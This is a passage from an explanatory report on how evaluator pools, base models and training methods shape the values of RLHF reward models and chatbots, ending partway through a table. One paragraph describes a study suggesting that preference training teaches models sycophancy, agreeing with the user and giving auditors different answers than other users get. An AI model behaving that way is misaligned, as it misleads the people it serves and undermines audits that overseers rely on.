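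Finished reward models differ in many ways, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own, using the same preference data and settings for a small Llama model and a small Gemma model. The two reward models still ended up with different values. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training.

Larger datasets reduced the difference between Llama and Gemma on a single contrast between two kinds of words. In experiments with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons, it took roughly 100,000 to make the difference small. A third base model, Qwen, favoured relationships even more than Gemma did, and 100,000 comparisons did not close its gap with either of the others. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, although its training method was designed to preserve some of the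 base model's abilities.

The models that Christian and colleagues trained were small, and one-word answers are an unusual test. People rarely ask a chatbot for the greatest thing ever, and evaluators rarely compare one-word answers, so the labels may have had little effect on these scores. The base model probably matters less on questions that the labels cover well. But reward models are built to score answers that nobody has judged, and values inherited from the base model have the most influence on those scores.

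This makes it risky to blame evaluators for a skew. Suppose two companies use different evaluator pools and different base models. The table uses invented numbers to show how much higher a reward model built from each combination of pool and base model would score an answer about freedom than one about love.

| Base model | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Gemma | +0.3 | +0.1 |

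If the first company used Llama and pool A and the second used Gemma and pool B, an auditor would see scores of +0.8 and +0.1. The pools account for 0.2 points of the difference and the base models for 0.5. The auditor can't work this out from the two finished models, because nobody has trained Llama with pool B or Gemma with pool A, and could easily conclude by mistake that the first company's evaluators cared much more about freedom.

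Comparing reward models that share a base model is a partial solution. Li and colleagues point to RM-Mistral-7B and Eurus-RM-7B, which have the same size and base model but learned from different preference data. The gap in accuracy between religions was 14.9 points for the first and 9.9 for the second, and the gap between locations was 8.1 and 5.1, so preference data evidently matters too. But different datasets also contain different prompts and answers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the evaluators. To do that, researchers need to have different evaluators judge the same material and then train the same base model on each set of labels, much as Ali and colleagues did with women and men.

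An auditor who can't retrain any models can still ask the base model the same questions. If it already has the skew, the evaluators did not introduce it, though they may have failed to correct it. If the skew appears only after reward training, the labels become a more likely cause. Even then, the cause need not be anyone's political preferences, as Fulay and colleagues' experiment with factual data shows.

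Values inherited from the base model also complicate the comparison between small and large pools. More comparisons narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma, and a few busy evaluators can supply 100,000 comparisons. A small pool could therefore replace the base model's values with its own, while a large and representative pool that gave few labels might leave the base model's values mostly in place.

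### From reward scores to a chatbot's answers

Training a language model on reward scores can turn a modest preference into a strong one. Suppose that 60% of evaluators' labels favour one answer over another, that the base model is equally likely to give either, and that the developer trains at β = 5. By the formula for the trained model, the odds of it giving the favoured answer are (60/40)⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, so it gives that answer about 88% of the time.

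| Labels favouring the first answer | Outputs at β = 1 | Outputs at β = 5 | Outputs at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

The outputs match the evaluators' split only if β is 1 and the base model gives both answers equally often. If the base model gives the first answer 80% of the time, the trained model will give it 86% of the time at β = 1 and 97% at β = 5. The base model's values can therefore affect the outputs in two ways: through the reward model, as Christian and colleagues showed, and through the language model's starting probabilities, which training adjusts but does not erase.

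In the extreme case, the minority's preferred answer almost disappears. Jiancong Xiao and colleagues named this "preference collapse" in a 2025 paper. Christian and colleagues cite that paper for the finding that the penalty for drifting from the base model can pass on bias. Text-davinci-003, which put over 99% of the probability on one option, appears to be an example of preference collapse. Santurkar and colleagues found that its answers resembled the single most common answers of liberals and moderates more than the range of views within either group. An auditor who checked only the most common answer would have concluded that the model represented Democrats very well.

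A language model trained with a biased reward model does not always acquire the bias. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) collected 554 opinion questions about countries from Reddit and scored possible answers with the Starling reward model. On average, the reward model rated 99.4% of other countries more negatively than the United States. But the language model that Starling's developers had trained with this reward model did not seem to share the bias. This may be because few of the training prompts involved opinions about countries, so the bias would have had little effect on training.

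Ryan and colleagues also compared four chat models with people in seven countries, using 245 survey questions. After preference training, all four had moved closer to American opinion relative to opinion in China, Jordan and Nigeria. There was no such shift relative to Germany, Australia or Brazil. Three of the four models had learned from GPT-4's judgements, so American evaluators may not have caused the shift directly. American preferences might have reached these models through GPT-4, which had its own human evaluators, or through pretraining.

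The skew can also appear before any reward training. In another test, Ryan and colleagues gave models transcripts of a word-guessing game played by speakers of American, Indian and Nigerian English, and asked for the secret word. The base models did about equally badly with all three. When a developer trained one of them, Mistral, to imitate sample answers, its accuracy rose by 29 points for American English, 20 for Nigerian English and 15 for Indian English. Later training on preferences changed much less. In this case most of the disparity came from the sample answers, and a different pool of evaluators would probably have changed it little.

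### Whose values assistants matched in 2026

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, tested ten newer commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. They asked each model questions from the European Social Survey 20 times and compared its most common answers with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries. On average, the models' answers were closer to those of richer, more educated and less religious people. Santurkar and colleagues found a similar pattern in OpenAI's models in 2023, but Elle's result for reward models was different.

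The differences between groups were fairly small. On a scale from 0 to 1, alignment was 0.039 higher for people who felt most comfortable with their household income than for those who felt least comfortable. It was 0.051 higher for Protestants than for Muslims and Orthodox Christians, and 0.090 higher for Swedes than for Bulgarians. A person's country predicted alignment about as well as 15 personal traits together, and reweighting each country to have the same mix of traits barely changed the differences between countries. People living on farms or in the countryside matched the models better than city dwellers did, which does not fit the picture of a wealthy urban elite.

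Alignment varied more between models than between groups, as in Elle's audit. Overall alignment ranged from 0.58 to 0.75. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large scored highest, and both tended to choose the middle of the scale. An answer in the middle is never very far from anyone's, so a high score may partly reflect noncommittal answers. Wightman and colleagues concluded that some groups' tendency to give stronger answers could explain part of the pattern of differences between groups, but not the main findings.

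An assistant's answers may also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) starts from the observation that evaluators tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their labels can teach a model to agree with its user. If a model infers that a political questionnaire comes from a researcher, it might give the answers it associates with researchers, and give other users different ones. Its answers would then reflect the evaluators' preference for agreement rather than their politics.

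Some mismatches may be deliberate. The European survey includes questions about gender equality and gay and lesbian people, and Wightman and colleagues report that most models either refuse to answer these or answer in support of equal rights. They think this could explain part of the lower match with religious respondents. A developer whose guidelines took such a position would get the same audit result even with a representative pool of evaluators, as long as the evaluators followed the guidelines.

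## Whether the pool ought to be representative

When an audit finds a mismatch between a reward model and the public, whether the mismatch is a fault depends on what the evaluators were there to do. Coyne distinguishes three roles evaluators could have, which lead to quite different views about who should be in the pool.

### Extension, evidence and authority

On the extension view, evaluators stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every answer. They should pick the answer the designers would have picked, and the designers can overrule them when they get it wrong. The pool doesn't need to be representative, and a pool of people who think like the company's staff would be ideal. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category because Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and screened contractors for agreement with them.

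On the evidence view, evaluators know something the designers don't, which could be a fact (such as whether two drugs interact) or what a community thinks. Designers who want facts need people with the relevant knowledge, and diversity helps where different people know different things. Designers who want to know what a community thinks need something like an opinion poll. Coyne therefore separates diversity (a wide range of people) from representation (the same mix as the population).

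On the authority view, evaluators' choices count because of who makes them, whether or not the choices are right. Coyne compares such a pool to a "mini-legislature" whose decisions bind the developer. Fair selection then matters in itself. If a mayor's friends met and voted exactly as the city council would have, the city would still have no reason to obey them.

A hired sample has a weak claim to this kind of authority. Coyne suggests that evaluators have it only if they are a random or representative selection of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by their judgments. InstructGPT's contractors met neither condition. A balanced survey sample may be representative, but it has no authority if the company can discard the labels it dislikes. Coyne also warns that a company could present its pool as an independent authority while keeping control, and so appear to shift the blame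 for harmful answers onto people who had little say.

Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, argue that on contested moral questions RLHF provides neither good grounds for thinking an answer is correct nor political legitimacy. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, reply that RLHF shouldn't be expected to provide these, because it is a technique for putting values into a system and works equally well whether experts or the public chose them. Both points seem right. If the choice of evaluators lacked legitimacy, training on their labels can't create it.

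### A dose, a joke and a question about abortion

Suppose a user asks how much of a painkiller an adult can safely take in a day. The authority view fits this question badly, because a vote can't change which doses are safe. The extension view also fails if evaluators copy the guesses of designers who aren't pharmacists. But the designers presumably want the chatbot to give the correct dose, in which case the best way to extend their judgement is to hire someone who knows it. Coyne recommends the evidence view here, with expert evaluators.

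Condorcet's jury theorem, a classic result about voting on facts, gives some support to replacing the pharmacist with a large crowd. If 101 people each have an independent 60% chance of picking the right dose, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if a common misconception lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. Steingrüber and Baum point out that real voters almost never meet the theorem's original conditions of independence and competence, though versions with weaker conditions exist. They also note that the theorem could apply to a panel of experts.

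A diverse pool of evaluators can still help with factual tasks. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) gives the example of an evaluator who notices a privacy risk in an answer because she knows of other datasets that an attacker could combine with it. Her colleagues miss the risk, and a majority label would discard her warning.

Suppose the user wants a joke for a wedding speech, and the chatbot suggests one about the groom's wheelchair. On the extension view, the company can apply its own standards, which may be stricter or looser than the public's. Coyne prefers the evidence view, with evaluators who represent the community and a record of how their judgments differed. But whether most people would find the joke offensive is a different question from whether it would hurt wheelchair users. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) argues that members of the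 group a statement might demean are usually well placed to judge the harm, because they would suffer it and have the most relevant experience.

A representative pool would contain few wheelchair users. If they make up 2% of the population and three random evaluators judge each joke, about 94% of jokes will reach nobody who uses a wheelchair. Deliberately recruiting more wheelchair users makes the pool less representative but probably better informed. *The Value of Disagreement* draws on standpoint theory, a branch of feminist philosophy, to caution that belonging to a group doesn't by itself make someone an expert on the harms it faces. That expertise comes from reflecting on those harms and resisting them together with others, so developers should work with community leaders and advocacy organisations. One drawback is that the leaders of such organisations may not find the same things offensive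 as the members they speak for.

The authority view implies that a representative pool could settle the matter by voting, which is hard to accept when 98% of the voters will never be the target of the joke.

The third user asks whether abortion is wrong. Parts of a good answer, such as what the law says, are factual and call for evidence. Whether the chatbot should take a side is a separate question. A poll would show how many people hold each view, but not which view is correct. Coyne thinks either the extension view or the authority view can fit questions on which reasonable people persistently disagree, but favours the authority view for political controversies because the answers affect everyone. One real advantage of the extension view is that the company remains clearly responsible for what its chatbot tells people.

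The three tasks need different evaluators, but a single overall preference label combines all three. Coyne's main recommendation is to collect a separate judgement of each quality from a pool suited to judging it. Someone must then decide how to weigh, for example, accuracy against inoffensiveness, and Coyne accepts that this again raises the question of whose judgement to use.

### Expertise, safety and consistency

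One argument against representative pools is that some evaluators know more than others. Most people can't tell whether a drug dose is correct, and on some moral questions, such as when a doctor may break a patient's confidence, a medical ethicist has thought harder than the average member of the public. A developer who gives everyone's judgement equal weight discards that knowledge.

But experts disagree about values too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists with similar training and the same instructions rate 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health. Their agreement, measured by an intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the qualities they rated, below the usual minimum of 0.40. Roughly speaking, less than a third of the variation in ratings came from differences between the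 answers. The psychiatrists agreed least on suicide and self-harm, where mistakes are most dangerous.

In interviews, the psychiatrists described different clinical philosophies, variously stressing safety, keeping the person engaged, and cultural background. Their ratings also differed systematically, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. A developer who hired only one of them would have trained that person's philosophy into the reward model, and the labels would not have revealed it. Three people can't show how common such differences are, and the correlations would also be low if most of the answers were about equally good. Jafari and colleagues conclude that a larger pool would not resolve the disagreement. It would still show how many psychiatrists hold each view.

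The problem extends beyond medicine. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that even philosophers, psychologists, legal scholars and medical ethicists would not all accept any single list of moral values. A defender of experts can reply that disagreement among experts doesn't make the public any wiser. Steingrüber and Baum mention a rule for acting under moral uncertainty, which scores each option under every moral theory, weights each score by the theory's plausibility, and picks the option with the highest total. Experts could apply this rule without agreeing on a theory, but they would have to agree on the weights.

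Safety is a separate concern. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that preferences can be misinformed, harmful or adaptive, meaning that people have adjusted them to their circumstances. For example, a patient who is used to being dismissed by doctors may see nothing wrong with a dismissive answer. If most evaluators enjoy flattery or want help harassing an ex-partner, a representative pool will teach a reward model to score such answers highly. The obvious remedy is to let the pool decide only within fixed limits. This deals with dangerous requests fairly well, but somebody must set the limits, which raises the same dispute over whether experts or the public should decide.

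Some people have no real preference for a pool to represent. Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that evaluators often answer unfamiliar moral questions almost at random, though less so when one answer is clearly better. They draw on a 1964 study by political scientist Philip Converse, who found that on several issues, people asked the same question months apart gave nearly random answers. Developers would learn little about the public's values from such answers, even if the pool were representative. But hired contractors also make up opinions on the spot, so the problem is a reason to question evaluators more carefully, not to prefer an unrepresentative pool. Developers could let people answer "don't know" or give them background information first. Evaluators who have studied an issue no longer match the public exactly, and their choices are better described as what the public might want if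 it had studied the issue too.

Conitzer and colleagues also raise the worry that feedback from diverse people could make a system's behaviour inconsistent. Suppose a pool consists of three equal groups. The first thinks that a certain answer is medical advice and that chatbots should never give medical advice. The second agrees that the answer is medical advice but doesn't mind chatbots giving it. The third would ban medical advice but doesn't think this answer counts. Two thirds of the pool would call the answer medical advice, and two thirds would ban medical advice, yet two thirds have no objection to the answer. Conitzer and colleagues reply that social choice theorists have long studied such conflicts and have tools to prevent them. A more uniform pool would produce fewer of these conflicts, but mainly because it leaves out people who disagree.

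### The claims of people who are affected

Conitzer and colleagues expect wider input to make systems fairer, catch problems that a narrow group would miss, and win broader acceptance. Experiments could test these claims about results. Another argument for representation doesn't depend on results.

Steingrüber and Baum imagine an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat because its designers think eating meat is wrong. If everyone has to shop through this assistant, the designers are imposing their values on people who don't share them. Nobody can prove that the designers' values are correct, so the imposition needs some other justification, and giving everyone affected a say might provide one.

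Steingrüber and Baum then raise several difficulties. If the user can easily buy meat elsewhere, the assistant is no more coercive than a vegan supermarket, and a variety of competing assistants might protect people better than a representative pool. Some of those affected may also reject the moral assumptions behind a democratic procedure, such as that every vote should count equally. And if people agree on very little, the rules they all accept may be too weak to restrain an AI system. Steingrüber and Baum favour a mixture of expert judgement and public input, at least for some uses, along with safeguards against AI monopolies.

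The reply about competing assistants works only for users. A job applicant can't choose which AI system the employer uses to read applications. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) describes effects like these as externalities, which fall on people who never agreed to them and receive no compensation. Non-users therefore have a stronger claim to be heard than users do.

### Users, a country, the world or those most affected

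Conitzer and colleagues would ideally consider the preferences of everyone affected by an AI system, and have others speak for those who can't easily state their preferences, such as small children. If asking everyone is impossible, they suggest asking a representative subset or elected representatives. But "everyone affected" is one of several possible target populations, and choosing a different one can reverse the result.

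Landlords might use a chatbot to write to tenants who are behind on rent. One possible draft threatens eviction. Another does too, but also explains how the tenant can contest it. The shares below are invented. The last column assumes that the base model is equally likely to give either draft and that the developer trains it at β = 3.

| Target population | Prefer the draft with only the threat | How often the trained model gives it |
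|---|---|---|
| Users (landlords) | 75% | 96% |
| Citizens of the landlords' country | 45% | 35% |
| The world | 60% | 77% |
| Tenants facing eviction | 10% | under 1% |

Each of these four pools would represent its own population perfectly. More evaluators or better sampling wouldn't help the developer choose between them.

Political philosophers call this the boundary problem. A vote can't solve it, because someone would first have to decide who may vote, and voting on that would raise the same problem. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, gives the example of Northern Ireland, where a unionist and an Irish nationalist could both want a referendum on the region's future and still disagree about which territory should hold it. When Stockholm held a referendum on congestion charges, only city residents could vote, although many people from the suburbs regularly drove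 in. Some theorists have concluded that democratic theory can't determine who belongs to "the people". Arrhenius disagrees, but accepts that a decision is democratic only if the right group voted on it.

The tenants in the example have the most at stake, but *Who Should Decide?* (2024) argues that being affected by a decision is not enough to justify a say in it. Rejected suitors care a great deal about whom someone marries but don't get a vote, and job candidates don't get a vote on whom a university hires. Often the interests of those affected should influence how a decision is made more than who makes it. A developer could apply this by keeping landlords as evaluators and instructing them to consider the tenant's position. This costs little, but landlords may be poor judges of what a frightened tenant needs to know.

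*Who Should Decide?* concludes that no single principle settles who should have a say, because the answer depends on the purpose of the activity and the values at stake. For a reward model, this suggests using different populations for different questions. Users are the natural judges of whether a letter is too long, but they have a much weaker claim to decide whether it should mention the tenant's rights.

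### Matching demographics and matching views

Once a developer has chosen a population, it usually tries to match the pool to it on traits such as age and sex. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 64% of American women and 55% of American men think abortion should be legal in all or most cases. By these figures, two randomly chosen women would disagree about 44% of the time, and a random woman and a random man about 47%. Sex is therefore a very weak predictor of someone's view on abortion. Political outlook predicts it much better. Among liberal Democrats, 93% support legal abortion, compared with 26% of conservative Republicans, so a random member of each group would disagree about 70% of the time.

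A pool can thus match the country on sex and still be badly skewed. Replacing every man in an evenly split pool with a woman would raise expected support for legal abortion by 4.5 points. In a pool of 100, replacing just ten conservative Republicans with ten liberal Democrats of the same sex would raise it by 6.7. (These are views about the law. People on both sides might prefer the same even-handed answer from a chatbot.)

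Other research supports this. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between evaluators, reports that moral values influence judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background does. It also warns against predicting an individual's labels from their group. According to *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024), demographic differences explain only part of the disagreement, and some of the rest has causes that few recruiters would think of. For example, Venezuelan workers labelled images "wrongly" because the Spanish names for some objects had slightly different meanings from the English ones. Even *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), which proposes demographic quotas for evaluators, concedes that they are "imperfect proxies for values".

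Demographic matching still matters on the authority view, because people may reasonably object to a pool that excludes their group even if the group's members would have voted the same way as the pool. On the evidence view, matching is useful only as far as demographic traits predict judgements or relevant knowledge.

Matching on views directly is hard because a developer would have to know which views matter. A pool with the right split on abortion could have the wrong one on almost anything else, as happened with optimism about AI in *Chain of Alignment*. Choosing evaluators by their opinions also makes it easy for a company to choose the outcome. As long as self-selection doesn't skew it, a large random sample avoids both problems, since it roughly matches the population even on traits nobody thought to measure.

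## Tests of ways to correct the pool or its effects

Developers can recruit different people, give some people's labels more weight, change how training combines the labels, or learn a separate reward for each user. These corrections address different problems, and several make another problem worse.

| Correction | Few people | Wrong mix of people | Combining rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruit more people in the same way | Improves | No effect | Unchanged |
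| Recruit to match the target population | Improves if the pool grows | Improves | Unchanged |
| Give more weight to under-represented people | Worsens | Improves if the group is present | Unchanged |
| Learn a reward per group and favour the worst-off | Worsens | Group shares stop mattering | Changed |
| Retrain a finished model to score groups' views equally | No effect | Narrows some gaps | Changed |
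| Fit several rewards to the split in votes | No effect | No effect | Changed |
| Learn a reward for each user | Worsens | Improves for users who give feedback | No common rule |

### Quotas

A quota fixes each group's share of the pool in advance. In the admissions example, 40% of applicants come from low-income families, and 10% of them prefer the essay answer, compared with 70% of higher-income applicants. If the company recruits exactly 60 higher-income and 40 low-income evaluators, picking at random within each group, the pool can't end up with too few low-income evaluators by chance. The variance of the estimated share of applicants who prefer the essay answer falls by about a third, so these 100 people are as informative as about 153 applicants picked at random.

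The gain depends on how well the trait used for the quota predicts opinions. By the Pew figures, sex is a weak predictor of views on abortion, so on that question a quota of 50 women and 50 men would make a sample of 100 people only about as accurate as a sample of 101 without the quota. Both calculations assume that recruits resemble the rest of their group. If the company fills its low-income quota from its own customers, it will still miss students who can't afford its service.

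### Public input

Some projects ask the public to write the rules as well as judge the answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes one that Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project. They recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the country on age, gender, income and geography, excluding people with no familiarity with generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on each other's statements, to propose 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates and unusable entries, 275 statements remained.

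The researchers used the votes to sort participants into two opinion groups. They then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other, and kept those above about 0.72. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and passes, while one with 99% support in the larger group and 65% in the smaller scores 0.64 and fails. About 87% of all participants agree with the statement that fails. The score doesn't depend on the groups' sizes, so recruiting too many people from one group would hardly change it, as long as the votes still produced the same two groups.

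The researchers turned the chosen statements into instructions such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and a language model used them to judge answers during training. They trained a second model on Anthropic's own constitution and kept everything else the same, which makes this an unusually well-controlled comparison.

The model with the public's constitution showed less bias than the other model on all nine dimensions of a test of social stereotypes, and did equally well on language and mathematics. Human raters found the two about equally helpful but slightly favoured the other model on harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to a 53% win rate.

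The public's model also matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well, scoring two to three points lower on OpinionQA for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often, which fits the public's emphasis on impartiality. People may not want a chatbot's opinions to match their own, so a lower score on such an audit is not necessarily a failure.

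Both models learned helpfulness from the same human feedback, so the project did not change that pool of evaluators. It also relied on a single AI judge to interpret the public's rules and resolve conflicts between them.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English and roughly a third living in the United States. Each person ranked four answers to each of five to 20 prompts, mostly on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. OpenAI then had a language model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

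OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into changes to the Model Spec, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. It did not ask the participants whether the proposed changes reflected what they meant. It also did not report retraining a model on the results, so any effect on a model's behaviour remains unmeasured. In Coyne's terms, the company kept the authority and used the participants as a source of evidence. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

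### Community Alignment and the choice of answers

Recruiting a better pool of evaluators can fail if they have only similar answers to choose from. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". A religious evaluator might want a reply that mentions faith, but if all four replies are secular, the label can only record which of those the evaluator prefers.

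The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to find out how common this problem is. Participants chose between answers that the researchers had written or edited to express different values, and their choices varied widely in every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, the answers from nearly all of them leaned towards secular values and self-expression. The range of values in the models' answers covered only 41% of the participants' preferences.

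Developers usually get several answers by running a model repeatedly with some randomness. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers produced this way included one that favoured traditional values. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" at once, the figure rose to 60%.

To test whether this affects training, they then took prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o choose the answer that best fitted a particular value, such as tradition. Models fine-tuned on choices between PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models, did little better than chance against the model before fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned on choices between deliberately varied answers from a single model won about 70–90% of comparisons. GPT-4o applied the chosen value to every pair, as if everyone in the pool held it, so recruiting more people with that value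 would not have solved the problem. But GPT-4o also judged the results, so the experiment doesn't show that people who hold traditional values would have liked the trained models.

Zhang and colleagues used varied answers to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Participants were paid between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. The dataset records which person gave each label, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Its labels are equivalent to about 56,000 independent ones by the design-effect formula, under the earlier assumption of ρ = 0.05 and equal contributions, compared with at most 400 for twenty people, however many labels they gave.

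The subset balanced on age, gender and ethnicity includes only 2,215 of the 3,603 people. Zhang and colleagues avoid calling even this subset representative, because their survey also matched people on education and region.

A smaller dataset can be better than a larger one for learning a country's values. *PLURAL* (2026) introduces another global dataset and reports better results with it than with Community Alignment for India and Brazil. It used about a third as many training examples for India and just over half as many for Brazil.

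### Reweighting and its cost

If a developer can't recruit a better pool, it can give some of the existing labels more weight. Suppose the target population is split evenly between two groups, but the pool has 90 people from group A and ten from group B. To restore the balance, the developer divides each group's share of the population by its share of the pool. Each person in A gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each person in B gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. Training multiplies each label's contribution to the Bradley–Terry loss by its evaluator's weight. (If people give different numbers of labels, the developer has to use shares of labels instead of shares of people.)

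The weights remove the skew but make the result less certain. Survey statisticians calculate the equivalent number of equally weighted people as follows:

Effective number = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The weights add up to 100, and their squares add up to 90 × 0.31 + 10 × 25, or about 278. The effective number is therefore 10,000/278, or 36. Half of the estimate now depends on the ten people in group B, each with 5% of the total vote, so one careless person in that group counts as much as nine people in group A.

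Adding people from the larger group barely raises the effective number, which is about 40 with 900 people from A and ten from B. Adding ten people from B to the original pool raises it from 36 to 65. A developer with a limited budget should therefore spend it on recruiting from the under-represented group, even if those people are harder to find.

Reweighting can still do much more good than harm. In the admissions example, a pool of 100 random customers had a 4% chance of favouring the grant answer, which most applicants prefer. Correct weights for income raise that chance to over 80%, if low-income customers have the same preferences as other low-income applicants. To apply the weights, the company would have to know each evaluator's income group, which an anonymous survey can't provide.

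If nobody from group B is in the pool, weighting cannot recover that group's preferences, because the formula divides by zero and there are no labels to multiply. The developer can give more weight to people who resemble the missing group in other ways, but this assumes they also have similar preferences.

Another option is to simulate the missing people with a language model. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 28,763 combinations of a survey question and a country. The method constructs demographic groups from public statistics, has a language model write several points of view for each group, and predicts how someone with each view would answer. Its predictions were closer to the real survey results than those of an earlier method that used one language model per broad community.

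Weighting the simulated groups by their estimated share of the population gave slightly worse results overall than counting them equally. The predictions were less accurate for the groups with the largest weights, so weighting magnified those errors. The weights were also approximate, because the researchers multiplied separate statistics for traits such as age and religion as if the traits were unrelated. This test used survey answers, but the same risk applies to preference labels, since correct population shares don't help much if the opinions being weighted are wrong.

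### Putting the worst-off group first

Reweighting gives each group its proper share of influence, but a minority can still be outvoted every time. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposes training for whichever group is worst off. The method first learns a reward model for each group by assigning each evaluator to the reward model that best predicts their labels, retraining each model on the labels of the people assigned to it, and repeating until the groups stop changing. This requires knowing which labels came from the same person, but not anyone's demographic traits. The method then trains one language model, at each step finding the group with the lowest average reward and adjusting the language model to raise that group's reward.

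Suppose that higher-income students make up 60% of applicants and value the essay answer at 8 and the grant answer at 4. Low-income students value them at 2 and 7. If the chatbot gives the essay answer with probability q, the average rewards are:

Higher-income students: 8q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + 4q

Low-income students: 2q + 7(1 − q) = 7 − 5q

Training might begin at q = 0.5, where higher-income students get 6 and low-income students get 4.5. Low-income students are worse off, so the method makes the grant answer more likely. It stops when the two rewards are equal, at q = 1/3. (This leaves out the penalty for drifting from the base model.)

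| Group | Always the essay answer | Always the grant answer | Essay answer one time in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-income students | 8 | 4 | 5.33 |
| Low-income students | 2 | 7 | 5.33 |
| Average over all applicants | 5.6 | 5.2 | 5.33 |

A rule that maximises the average would always give the essay answer. Under the max-min rule, each higher-income student loses 2.67 points and each low-income student gains 3.33. The overall average falls from 5.6 to 5.33.

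The calculation doesn't use the groups' sizes, so a skewed pool would produce the same result if it still measured each group's rewards accurately. The groups' true shares of the population have no effect either. If only 1% of applicants came from low-income families, the rule would still take 2.67 points from each of the other 99%, and the average would fall from 7.94 to 5.33. Someone who thinks a group's size should matter therefore has reason to reject the rule even when the pool is perfect.

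The calculation also assumes that the two groups' rewards are on the same scale. The Bradley–Terry loss determines only differences between scores, so the developer could add 3 points to both of the low-income students' values and fit their labels equally well. The rule would then give the essay answer two-thirds of the time instead of one-third. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, acknowledge this problem and assume a restricted form of reward that makes comparisons between groups possible. In practice, the choice of zero point for each group's scores could easily determine which group counts as worst off.

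Rules that favour equality also need more information from each person. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one answer is worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but the max-min rule selects the first answer. A dataset with only one comparison per person can't show this difference.

### How well MaxMin-RLHF works

Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate evaluators from two groups with conflicting preferences. They first trained an ordinary reward model on pools with different mixes of the two groups. When the groups were equal in size, the model correctly predicted 70% of the second group's choices. Most of the decline came when the first group was twice as large, where accuracy for the second group was 49%. It was 42% when the first group was ten times as large. Accuracy for the first group stayed between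 67% and 73%.

They then compared language models trained on these rewards with an untrained model. With the 10:1 pool, the trained model won 45% of comparisons when GPT-4 judged by the smaller group's preferences. With an even pool it won 52%, and with MaxMin-RLHF it won 60%. The MaxMin model seems to have learned from an even pool too, so about seven points of the 15-point improvement came from balancing the pool and eight from changing the method. Both figures are rough, because a win rate based on 50 test prompts has a standard error of about seven points.

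The first group did no worse with MaxMin-RLHF in this test. Its win rate was 57.5%, compared with 56% for the ordinary method on an even pool. In another experiment, most simulated evaluators wanted positive film reviews and the rest wanted short ones, so a short, positive review could satisfy both groups. The majority has to give something up only when no answer suits both groups. MaxMin-RLHF also takes more compute to run. *MPO* (2025) notes that it requires several reward models and compute-intensive reinforcement learning, and that competing goals can make training unstable.

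The main weakness of MaxMin-RLHF is that each group's reward model learns only from that group's labels. The method gives priority to the worst-off group, but it estimates that group's preferences poorly if the group is small. If a group gave 1% of 10,000 labels, its reward model has 100 to learn from, and its typical estimation error will be about ten times as large as if the group had given all 10,000. Mukherjee and colleagues found that MaxMin-RLHF needed a minority share of around 20% before the two groups came close to parity.

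Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, assumes that the groups have some preferences in common. It learns a small set of shared features from everyone's labels, then learns how much weight each group gives to each feature. If people in both groups dislike rambling answers, the model can learn to recognise rambling from the majority's labels and needs the minority's labels only to learn how much that group dislikes it.

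Mukherjee and colleagues tested both methods on film reviews and school mathematics problems. The table shows how well the trained models satisfied the minority. A model trained on the true rewards scored 0.81 for reviews and 0.41 for mathematics.

| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
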